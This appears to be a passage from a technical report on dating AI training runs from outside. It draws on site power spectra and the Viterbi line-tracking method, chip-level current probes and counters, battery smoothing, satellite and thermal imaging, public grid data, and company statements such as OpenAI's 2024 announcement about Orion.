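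One main job takes 90% of the simulated site's AI load, four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the remaining 5%. The main job is training in half of the traces and inference in the other half, with the same kind of small jobs in the background of both. The detector has to identify which type of main job each trace contains.

Simulated training alternates between a high-power phase, which fills 55 to 80% of each iteration, and a low-power phase that draws about 30% less. Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (Hz). Simulated inference has no regular cycle, because requests join and leave all the time and the power fluctuates at many rates at once. The researchers deliberately made these fluctuations large to make the test hard.

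A spectrum breaks a fluctuating signal down into regular oscillations and shows how strong they are at each frequency. Training concentrates much of the fluctuation in power draw in a narrow spike near 1 Hz, called a spectral line, while inference spreads it over a broad band.

The frequency of a training run's power swings drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one slow component slows the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of production clusters in which overheated chips, overloaded processors or crowded networks slowed training by tens of percent, for anything from less than a minute to hours. Temperature changes shift the speed by another 1 to 2% over a day. The simulation therefore lets the frequency drift at random while pulling it back towards its original value. A simple test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency caught 98% of runs with a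 steady frequency, but only 23% when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz.

To follow the line, the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It processes 300 seconds of readings at a time, cut into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it computes the spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide, and gives every bin a contrast:

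L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength of the oscillation in bin k during frame j, and M(j) is the median strength across that frame's bins. A bin at the median scores 0, and a bin e (about 2.7) times as strong scores 1. The detector then finds the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's bin in frame j, and the maximum is over all possible paths. The first sum is larger for paths that stay on strong bins. The second subtracts a penalty λ, set to 1, for every bin the path moves between one frame and the next. A path can therefore follow a drift of about one bin every eight seconds if the line is bright enough to outweigh the penalty. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

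An inference trace also has a best path, but that path has to jump between random peaks and is penalized for each jump. One inference trace scored 0.73. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, which 1% of the traces without a main training run exceeded by chance. At that threshold, the detector flagged every training trace when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift they tried.

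These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is modest by laboratory standards. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to capture it. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32%, because the high and low halves of a one-second cycle cancel out. Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out false frequencies. Cadences above 1 Hz are too fast for it and appear in its record at false, lower frequencies, where the detector still catches them. A meter that filters these out would need about 3.4 readings a second. An ordinary 15-minute average is 1,800 times too long, and the hourly figures that grid operators publish are coarser still.

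A flag means that the site's power has a persistent rhythm like that of training, but other sources can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues point to batch inference, in which servers repeat the same steps in unison, and to the chips' power controllers. On a single Nvidia A100, they measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. This effect should matter less in large clusters because the controllers of separate cards are not synchronised. Their combined oscillation grows roughly with the square root of the number of cards, while that of a synchronised training job grows in proportion to the number of cards. With 30,000 cards, the controllers' oscillation would be about 170 times weaker relative to training than it is on one card.

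The researchers also simulated five loads that were not training and scored them with three classifiers more elaborate than the path tracker. Each classifier labeled each load as training in at least 97% of traces. One of the loads ran complete training steps and then discarded the result. This matters for dating a run's start because developers test new clusters heavily before a launch, as the Marin team did for a month. If the tests use training code, the meter would show a training rhythm weeks before the first update to the model the developer keeps.

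Kimpson and colleagues stress that all their detection rates come from simulated traces. The training half of the simulation has some support in published measurements, but they devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real data. A study with real multi-chip training and an external meter is planned. Until then, the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to the simulated site, and a verifier at a real site would have to set the threshold using that site's own records from periods without training.

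One published trace suggests that the detector could miss some runs even if nobody is trying to hide them. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment on a power trace based on one from Choukse and colleagues, in which the largest dips come about every 22 seconds. That is about 0.045 Hz, far below the 0.3 Hz at which the detector's search begins. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but would then need much longer frames, because a 16-second frame covers less than one cycle.

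### Sensors closer to the chip

A meter at the chip loses less of the signal than one at the site's supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

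Training stood out mainly through the optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this step to be limited by the chip's memory speed, which would explain why it appears as a brief dip with its own frequency pattern. Since a run is the span from the first weight update to the last, this dip is the most direct physical evidence of a boundary from any of these sensors. The useful signal lay mostly below 20,000 Hz, and performance barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

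In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own counters instead of an external sensor. They read nine counters, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is too slow for the site-level detector but is enough here, because the classifier can combine several signals and does not depend on a one-second rhythm. But software under the operator's control reports the counters, so the result holds only if something prevents the operator from altering them.

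Both studies sort short recordings into classes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) comes closer to continuous monitoring. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 for 23.4 hours and trained a model only on declared work, which was inference and idling. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look unlike that work, and clears it after five normal windows in a row. On a test day with 188 bursts of training between stretches of inference, it detected every burst, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

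| Position of the sensor | Readings per second | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | 2 to 20 | Simulated traces | At least 96% of training windows flagged, 1% false alarms |
| Cable to one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One H200, 930 traces | 97% accuracy across three classes of work |
| Cable to one chip (Kimpson) | About 200,000 | One H200, 23.4 hours | All 188 bursts detected, one alarm in 8.8 hours |
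| Counters on the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Nine chip types, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false positives |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the sensors. The chip-level results come from real hardware, but the two probe studies tested only one chip each. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Reference recordings may also become less reliable over time. In a rough check, Kimpson found that a reference made in a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. His main reference drew on several sessions and did much better, but his recordings cover only five days, so they don't show whether it would still work in the third month of a three-month run.

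A verifier can detect a synchronous training job by probing a small sample of a cluster's chips, because all the chips in the job train together. This avoids the expense of wiring a probe to every chip. If a run occupies 20,000 of a site's 30,000 chips, ten probes on randomly chosen chips would all miss it only about once in 59,000 tries. The share of probes that detect training also gives a rough estimate of how many chips the job uses, which is another input to the compute formula.

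### From flags to dates

Kimpson and colleagues ask whether a site is training a model. They do not try to date the run's start or end, but their detection rates are enough to work out how to do so.

A day contains 288 windows of 300 seconds, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with no main training run produces about three flags a day. If a verifier installs the meter 30 days before pretraining begins, the first false flag will arrive, on average, a little over eight hours after installation. An analyst who dates the start from the first flag will be almost 30 days early and overestimate a 90-day run by about a third. The last flag is no more reliable as an end date, since false flags continue after the run stops.

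Identifying a boundary therefore requires a sustained sequence of flags. The table gives average waiting times for three simple rules, assuming independent results across windows, a 1% false-alarm rate and a 96% detection rate.

| Rule for declaring a start | Average time between false starts | Average time to confirm a real start |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8.3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Two flags in a row | 35 days | 11 minutes |
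| Three flags in a row | 9.6 years | 16 minutes |

Requiring three consecutive windows to confirm a run's start is a good choice. Confirmation takes about 15 minutes, and the analyst can then date the start to the first of those windows. The remaining error of five or ten minutes is negligible on a 90-day run.

The same rule can't be reversed to find the end, because failures during training also cause three misses in a row. At a 96% detection rate, the detector misses about 11 windows a day while training is running normally, but chance produces three misses in a row only about once in 57 days. Failures are much more frequent, and a job that fails every three hours, with outages that often last an hour or two, would seem to end several times a day. A sensible rule would wait for about a day without a sustained sequence, then date the end to the last window of the last sequence. This dates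 the end as precisely as the start, but the observer has to wait a day to do so. An announced pause would also look like an end until training resumed.

The flags can also give active time, the term that the compute formula needs and that calendar dates only approximate. If a period contains N windows and F of them carry flags, then

active windows = (F − 0.01 × N) ÷ (0.96 − 0.01)

The invented pretraining run spans 90 days, or 25,920 windows, and the chips train on 80 of those days. The detector would flag about 22,118 of the 23,040 active windows and 29 of the others, for a total of 22,147. From that total, the formula gives 23,040 active windows, or 80 days. If the detector actually flagged every active window, the same formula would give about 83 days, an error of about 4%.

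For long-term monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues use a cumulative test. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 training-free windows and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. Each window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and the test raises an alarm when the running product exceeds 1,000. This keeps the false-alarm rate for a whole run at 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated training-free days, the test raised three false alarms. Operators can deliberately conceal a run if they accept slower or less efficient training, but in the simulation the test still caught at least 87% of hidden runs within a day.

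The test works well for establishing that a run exists but would be poor at dating its start. A window that outscores all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies the running product by about 35, so if the meter went live as the run started, two such windows, or ten minutes of clear training, would trigger the alarm. Without training, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, and a run that starts later has to reverse that decline first. After one day without training, even a perfectly clear run would take 90 minutes to trigger the alarm, and after 30 days it would take 39 hours. An analyst who wants a start date could reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which brings the delay back to about ten minutes but gives up the guarantee on false alarms.

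These calculations assume that false alarms are independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that on a real site they may not be, for instance when some background load persists for weeks. A batch-inference job with a training-like rhythm could produce thousands of false flags in a row, and no rule about consecutive flags would remove them. The verifier would have to identify the job by other means, such as a catalogue of the site's known rhythms or the operator's own records.

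### Chips that pass to another job

A run's boundaries are sharpest when the chips fall idle, but developers avoid that because idle chips cost money. If the chips switch to inference when pretraining ends, the spectral line that training produces in the power signal disappears, even if the total load hardly changes. A fast meter can therefore show when the switch happened, though a utility's record might not.

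The boundary is harder to find when one training run follows another on the same chips. Each run has its own cadence, which depends on factors such as the model's size, the amount of data in each iteration and the network. If a run at 0.8 Hz gave way to one at 1.2 Hz, the line would jump by about six bins. That jump would take only six points from a sum over 36 frames, lowering V by about 0.17. A strong line could probably still be detected despite that drop, so the flags might continue through the change without a break. The best path would show the jump, so a verifier who wants to date the change should keep the paths as well as the flags.

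A jump in cadence is still only a hint. The Marin team changed how its chips exchanged data partway through pretraining, and a change like that, or adding chips to the cluster, could alter the cadence within one run. A developer could also train a new version of a model on the same chips with nearly the same cadence. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't tell which run a line belongs to or how large that run is. To estimate the size, a verifier would need the site's total energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computation could be consistent with a power trace. They describe the limit as weak against an operator who cheats, though Kimpson adds that it tightens sharply when the verifier can re-run the declared work.

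### Power smoothing and power caps

The large, fast power swings that make training visible to a verifier are also a problem for grid operators. Generators can't follow swings of tens of megawatts in under a second, and Jensen and colleagues report that some new data centre projects have been turned down because of the instability. Developers and suppliers are therefore building equipment that smooths the load.

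Jensen and colleagues' design places a battery between each rack of chips and the building's supply. When the chips' power drops by 80%, the battery charges, so the power drawn from the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds. This delay hardly matters for dating a run's start or end, since even a 15-minute meter reading would be nearly the same without the battery.

The effect on the cadence is far larger. In the simplest description of such a battery, a swing at frequency f keeps a fraction of its size equal to

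1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

where τ is the time the smoothed load takes to cover about two-thirds of a sudden change. The prototype spreads a fall over roughly 40 seconds, which suggests a τ of about ten seconds. A swing at 1 Hz would then shrink to about one sixty-third of its size, and an 80% swing would become little more than 1%. The battery would shrink the other fluctuations behind it as well, so a very quiet meter might still pick out the line. Kimpson and colleagues did not test smoothing on this scale, and they accept that a store big enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signature. The slower dips in the 22-second trace would keep about a third of their depth.

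Capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 systems smooth power swings lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, so they would leave a one-second cycle mostly intact. Some operators run dummy calculations to fill the dips in power use. For its GB200 chips, Nvidia describes adjustable limits on how fast power can change, a minimum power level, and timers that delay the drop in power when work stops. The timers would make a run appear to end later, presumably by seconds or minutes.

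If batteries smooth a site's power draw, the verifier's best option is to move the meter. A battery at the site's substation doesn't smooth the supply to each hall, so a meter on the hall's cable still records the training cadence. If the battery serves a row of racks, the meter can go between the battery and the chips. It can also go on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training to cancel the swings. The verifier needs sensors closer to the chips only when the batteries are inside the racks. A utility whose meter is at the edge of the site has none of these options.

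A power cap can look like the end of one run and the start of a smaller one in a utility's record. At times of peak demand, operators may lower the power limit on their chips for up to several hours while the run continues. Colangelo and colleagues found that training slows by less than the power falls. The percentage cut in power was a median of 1.27 times the percentage loss of throughput for ordinary models, and 2.10 times for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models. At those ratios, a 30% cut in power would slow an ordinary model by roughly 24% and the fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model by about 14%. Converting the energy directly into FLOP would therefore somewhat understate the work done during the cap.

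### Reinforcement learning and the end of post-training

The switch from pretraining to post-training may also be visible in power readings. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues took from Ko and Zhu, power cycles more slowly during fine-tuning than during pretraining, at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and falls by about 80% in the low phase of each cycle, compared with 30% during pretraining. A power cycle that stops briefly, then resumes at a lower frequency with larger swings, would be consistent with the end of pretraining.

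RL, which mixes inference with weight updates, is much less well understood from outside. There seem to be no public measurements of a large cluster's power during RL. The nearest equivalent is Kimpson's test day, when one chip switched between inference and bursts of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, but 47 of them began while the alarm from earlier activity was still on, so it could not have timed those starts separately. This would not affect the dating of a whole RL phase, which depends only on the first and last bursts.

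The mixture of work causes more trouble at the site's meter. Suppose that all the chips spend 20 minutes generating attempts, then five minutes updating the weights, and repeat this cycle. Only about one window in five would contain much training. A rule that required three flags in a row would never fire, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that training had ended with pretraining. Counting the flags each day would work better. The detector would flag up to about 55 windows a day during the RL phase, compared with about three from false alarms, and fewer than one training-free day in a thousand would produce ten or more flags. The analyst could therefore date the start and end of the RL phase to the day.

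The cycle lengths in this example are invented, and real ones could be less favourable. If the developer generates attempts on most of the chips while a small group of chips continuously updates the weights, the site's load would be mostly inference, and the small group's signal might be too faint to detect. The end of such a phase would be even harder to date, because the same chips might go on running the same kind of inference for customers. A verifier would then need sensors on the chips that perform the updates to date the end, and would have to know which chips those were.

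## Satellite images, site records and public grid data

An analyst working from public information can't measure a data centre's power use but can often work out when a company finished building it. A training run that needs a particular hall can't start until the hall has power and cooling, so the date the hall becomes operational is the earliest the run could have started. That date doesn't show when the run ended, because the hall goes on operating for years.

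### Dating a new hall

Epoch AI keeps dated timelines for many of the largest AI sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the method, which combines satellite and aerial images with permits and company disclosures. The analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, because it is large, outdoors and hard to hide. Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is a useful case because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a reason for almost every date in its timeline.

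| Date | Epoch's entry |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Building 1 operational, six months after its roof was complete |
| 29 July 2024 | Building 2 has three cooling towers |
| 19 November 2024 | Building 2 operational, eight months after its roof was complete, with the cooling towers apparently just finished |
| 16 March 2025 | No obvious construction at Building 2; work on Building 3's roof has started |
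| 21 April 2025 | "Confident" that Building 2 is operational |
| 21 October 2025 | Crews still installing Building 3's generators; two of its cooling towers have fans |
| 15 May 2026 | Building 3 almost complete |
| 30 June 2026 | Building 3 operational (estimate) |

Epoch used the roof and outdoor equipment to judge when each building began operating, and did not observe any chips at work. The time it allowed between roofing and operation differed by two months between the first two buildings.

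Three dates help establish when Building 2 began operating. Its cooling was unfinished on 29 July 2024, Epoch's best estimate for the start is 19 November, and by 21 April 2025 Epoch had no serious doubt that the building was running. The first and last dates are 266 days apart, about three times the length of a typical documented pretraining run. Treating 19 November as the earliest a run could have started might rule out one that really happened, so the safer limit is late July, the last date on which the building clearly couldn't have run. Even that is not quite safe, because three cooling towers might have cooled part of the building.

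The June date for Building 3 is less well supported, because it is extrapolated from a mid-May 2026 image of a nearly finished building. That was the latest of the five high-resolution images of the campus that Epoch lists, and Epoch had added no more by early September. The previous image is from October, so if the building had opened during the winter, the images alone could only have placed the opening within a window of almost seven months.

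Such a date helps more if the hall was new when the run ended. Suppose a model needed Building 2 and finished pretraining on 1 May 2025. If the run lasted 30 to 180 days, it started between 2 November and 1 April, so the July limit adds nothing and the November estimate rules out only 17 days. If a run that needed Building 3 ended on 1 October 2026, the estimated opening would cap its length at 93 days instead of 180, and the mid-May image would cap it at 139.

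Satellite images sometimes show that a hall is operating. At Meta's site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites coloured motion artifacts on many cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Satellite cameras usually record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade leaves a coloured smear. The smear shows that the hall was running by the day of the image, but it may have opened weeks earlier.

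### Company dates, permits and missing sites

Company announcements can be more precise than images. Epoch judged from an image of 26 September 2025 that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* (2026) puts their opening at the end of that month.

Announcements made before a site opens are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the claims of Khazna, a Gulf data centre company, with images of its site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. It also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.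 Cleanview, which sells data on energy and data centre projects, found a similar case in Texas, where the developer Fermi America claimed to have finished the first stage of construction when satellite images showed no buildings going up.

These errors make a hall look ready before it is. An announced date of this kind still gives a loose earliest possible start, but using it as an estimate of when training began risks dating the run too early.

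Permits and utility notices help to date a site's power supply, but a training run can start before the site connects to the grid. Epoch notes that xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion both ran their first stages on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. Construction methods are also changing. Cleanview reports that Meta has put up tents powered by gas turbines at its Prometheus campus in Ohio. A rule that assumes a data center starts operating six or eight months after its roof goes on would probably give too late a date for a tent.

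Clouds can block a satellite's view of a site, recent high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 have ten-metre pixels, too coarse to show a cooling fan. Most sites also have no published timeline. When Epoch launched its hub in late 2025, the 13 sites it covered held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Six of the eight proposed AI agreements it reviews include satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden sites. To time a run, an analyst must also know which site the developer used. Even at Omaha, Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively.

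### When the run didn't need the new hall

The opening date of a new data hall sets the earliest possible start of a training run only if the run couldn't have begun without that hall. A developer can start a run without the new hall in three ways.

A training run can begin with some weeks of pretraining on older chips in a hall that has been open for years, then continue from a checkpoint on new machines. Suppose a run spends 90 days on an older cluster equivalent to 20,000 H100s and its last 63 days on a new one equivalent to 199,000. An analyst who assumes the run began when the new hall opened would estimate 63 days instead of 153. The error in the compute estimate would be smaller, because the older cluster contributed only 13% of the total.

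A developer can add chips while a training run is under way. Epoch estimates that the Omaha campus had the equivalent of 88,000 H100s before Building 3 opened and 199,000 after. If a run had started there on 1 April 2026, expanded into Building 3 on 30 June and ended on 1 September, it would have used 20.5 million H100-days. Counting only from the opening of Building 3 gives 12.5 million, which is 39% too low, and makes the run look less than half as long as it was. Satellite images can show that a campus grew during the likely period of a run, but not whether the new building was used for that run or for something else.

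The third possibility is a run spread over several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both used data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of each batch of data, and then exchanges results with the other sites, as the chips in one cluster do.

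Long distances between sites need not slow a training run much. Epoch analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and a signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds. With enough fibre, the sites would exchange data for each batch in less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would lengthen by five days at most.

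When a run is spread across several sites, the opening date of one site gives only the earliest date that site could have joined, since the run could have started at whichever site was ready first. Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, because a long-distance network adds points of failure, but Microsoft already plans to link its data centres for training across regions. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because separate sites can generate attempts without exchanging results every few seconds.

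An analyst can sometimes rule out all three by checking whether the older chips could have done the work. If a model needed far more compute than the developer's existing sites could have supplied before its release, most of the training must have happened in the new hall, though a short early phase could still have run elsewhere.

### Heat from orbit

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for monitoring a data centre's construction than its operation, when the visible signs may be little more than parked cars. Heat is a more direct sign of operation, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat.

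The British company SatVu operates HotSat-2, a satellite that records mid-wave infrared radiation with pixels 3.5 metres across. It launched on 30 March 2026 and became operational on 29 June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, compared it with older public satellites in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026): "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." Customers can have it image the same site repeatedly. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images can show whether all or only part of a data centre is live.

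If that claim holds, two images could narrow down when a hall opened, since it would be cold in the one taken before and warm in the one taken after. As a partial precedent, HotSat-2 recorded activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it.

There is little evidence on thermal imaging of data centres. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, and described it as showing near-real-time activity. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports the company's claim that the image revealed which substations and cooling systems were under load. But the image was about two years old. It came from the company's first satellite, before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says that satellite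 worked only from June to December 2023. A single image also can't show a change, and bitcoin machines give off heat much as AI chips do. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of AI data centres to future research.

Even frequent thermal images would not date the run, because the hall is also warm during testing before the launch and during any inference afterwards. An operator could also try to hide the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a submerged cluster drawing 150 to 200 megawatts and concludes that its heat, released at depth, would not produce a surface plume like those that satellites have tracked from coastal nuclear plants.

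### A 300-megawatt site in public grid data

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), a US federal agency, publishes hourly electricity demand on its Hourly Electric Grid Monitor, where anyone can download it. The figures come from balancing authorities, which match supply to demand within their areas. *Carbon Explorer* (2022) matches Meta's data centres to these areas, placing the Eagle Mountain site, for instance, in the eastern area of the utility PacifiCorp. Some areas have no separate series, so *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) had to use a larger neighbour's figures for Duke Energy Progress.

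Whether a new site is visible depends mostly on how much other demand the figure includes. Suppose that a 300-megawatt site switches on all at once, and that an analyst can predict an area's hourly demand from the weather and the calendar to within a typical error of 3%. The 3% is an assumption, and a good forecaster might do better. To see the step at three times the random error, the analyst has to compare average demand over n hours before the change with n hours after it, where

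n = 2 × (3e ÷ 300)²

and e is the typical error in megawatts.

| Area | Demand (megawatts) | Site's share | Typical error (megawatts) | Hours needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennelec, a utility zone in Pennsylvania | 2,896 (2025 summer peak) | 10.4% | 87 | 2 |
| Dominion, mainly Virginia | 23,905 (2025 summer peak) | 1.3% | 717 | 103 |
| ERCOT, most of Texas | 74,500 (weekly average, August 2026) | 0.4% | 2,235 | 999 |

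The Pennelec figure comes from Grid Status. The Dominion figure comes from EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), and the Texas figure comes from EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026).

If each hour's error were independent, an analyst could detect the site within hours in the small Pennelec zone, but in Texas's ERCOT grid would need about six weeks of data on each side of the change in the site's load. Hourly errors aren't independent, because a heatwave raises demand for days. With only one independent reading a day, the analyst would need two days of data on each side for Pennelec, more than three months for Dominion and nearly three years for ERCOT. In the week after its August record, ERCOT's average demand fell by 800 megawatts, more than twice the site's load.

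Sites rarely switch on all at once. Each of Omaha's buildings adds 79 megawatts of computing equipment, or roughly 100 megawatts with cooling and other overheads. A step of that size is about 3.5% of Pennelec's peak, which is close to the assumed error for a single hour, so an analyst would need 14 hours of data on each side of the step to detect it. Growth in regional demand also makes such steps harder to detect.

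### Stargate Abilene in the Texas data

The closest published attempt to detect an AI site in public grid data uses ERCOT's load distribution factors, which divide the grid's demand among points on its network. FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026) found that the highest hourly loads at two substations beside the Abilene campus had risen by about 400 megawatts combined in 2026. Grid Status had predicted a few months earlier that the campus would become visible even in the figures for ERCOT's West zone, where demand had hardly grown in five years.

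FactSet was trying to explain electricity prices and did not try to date any training. A rise in the highest hourly load shows that the campus was drawing more power by the time of the peak, but not what the chips were doing, and the campus's two open buildings were already running both training and inference. No published work appears to have dated the start or end of a training run from satellite images, thermal images or public grid data.

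Anyone who tried it at Abilene would also have to allow for the site's own gas turbines. Grid Status counts ten, totaling 368 megawatts. Crusoe, the builder, calls them backup, but Grid Status expects the operators to use them in summer and winter, when grid electricity is expensive. If all ten started on a hot afternoon, the campus's demand on the grid could fall by almost as much as FactSet saw it rise, which would look like the end of a run to an analyst using public data even though training continued.

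Other industry can also be mistaken for a data centre. The same Texas figures showed increases from a gas export terminal and a steel mill. Grid Status' *West Texas and Northern Virginia, Harbingers of Load Growth* describes a nearly flat daily profile in far west Texas, where oil and gas extraction and bitcoin mining had raised demand, so a steady round-the-clock load is weak evidence of training. In Dominion's area, where many data centres share the grid, FactSet found that demand rose 8.4% in a year despite cooler weather, but a regional rise like that can't be attributed to one site, let alone one run.

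ERCOT knows how much electricity each large customer uses but publishes only totals. Its *February TAC Report* (2026) merges any category with fewer than five customers to protect their data.

### What an average keeps and what it loses

Even a perfect hourly record of one site's power demand would show only changes in its level. If demand rises by 300 megawatts and stays at the new level, every later reading includes the full rise, however long the averaging period. The reading that spans the change also indicates when it happened. For example, if the hourly averages are 0, 100 and 300 megawatts and demand rose in a single step, the step came 40 minutes into the second hour.

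The training cycle cancels out almost completely within each reading, and it is easy to work out how little remains. For a smooth swing of a megawatts above and below the mean, repeating f times a second, an average over T seconds can differ from the true mean by at most

a ÷ (π × f × T)

At a 300-megawatt site whose draw falls by 30% once a second, a is 45 megawatts. The cycle can shift a 15-minute average by at most 16 kilowatts and an hourly average by at most 4 kilowatts. Both shifts are less than 0.01% of the site's load, and ordinary changes in cooling would hide them.

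Some records cover individual sites. Computer Weekly analysed half-hourly data for 96 data centres, from the start of 2023 to April 2026, from UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the south-east and east of England. The data groups the sites by the voltage at which they connect. An analyst could use such data to time the arrival of a large load to within half an hour, if they could tell which site the data came from. But the region's data centres are small by frontier standards. Computer Weekly separately counted 80 of them with a combined capacity of 798 megawatts, an average of about 10 megawatts each.

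## Company statements, leaks and hiring

Satellite images and grid data don't show which model a site is training, but when a developer's staff mention a run in public, an analyst can attach a date to a particular model. The date is rarely the first or last day of the run. It is usually the day of the remark, by which time the run had already begun or ended.

### What a statement can bound

| Wording used on a given day | Start of the run | End of the run |
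|---|---|---|
| "will begin training" | No latest date | No date |
| "has begun training" | That day at the latest | No date |
| "is training now" | That day at the latest | That day at the earliest |
| "has finished training" | No useful date | That day at the latest |

A statement that a training run "will begin" doesn't establish its latest possible start date, because plans slip. If the speaker is truthful, the run hadn't started on the day of the statement, but this is weak evidence of the earliest start date because a smaller version of the run may already have been under way.

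It is tempting to pair "has begun" with "has finished" and subtract one date from the other. But if a developer said on 1 March that a run had begun and on 1 June that it had finished, the run could have started the previous autumn, or ended on 2 March. The 92 days between the statements are neither a minimum nor a maximum. The limits on length come from different pairs of dates:

longest possible run = first report that it had finished − last day it had not yet begun

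shortest possible run = last day it was still going − first report that it had begun

Developers seldom announce that a run hasn't started or is still going. In practice, analysts assume that an announcement came soon after the run started or ended, and most of the uncertainty is about the length of that delay.

### OpenAI's May 2024 statement and Orion

On 28 May 2024, while announcing a new safety committee, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". The run had therefore started by that date, but "recently" could mean two days or two months earlier. OpenAI did not name the model or say whether "training" meant pretraining.

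Press coverage made OpenAI's statement sound more definite than it was. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model* (2024) reported on 28 May that OpenAI "begins training" the model, which implies that training started that day, and added that the model was presumably GPT-5. An analyst who accepted that guess and treated GPT-5's release in August 2025 as the end of training would have inferred a run of more than 14 months.

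The better candidate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If so, the large 2024 run probably trained Orion, although the May statement doesn't confirm this.

A leak gave an approximate end date. OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024) reproduces a report from The Verge, whose source said that OpenAI researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing Orion's training. The time from 28 May to September is 96 to 125 days. If training had "recently" begun on 28 May, it may have started up to two months earlier, which widens the range to 96 to 186 days. Together, the two statements remove runs shorter than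 96 days from the prior range of 30 to 180 days but don't lower its upper end.

That range holds only if the party took place soon after pretraining ended. If pretraining ended in mid-July and the researchers were instead celebrating the end of fine-tuning, pretraining could have lasted as little as 48 days.

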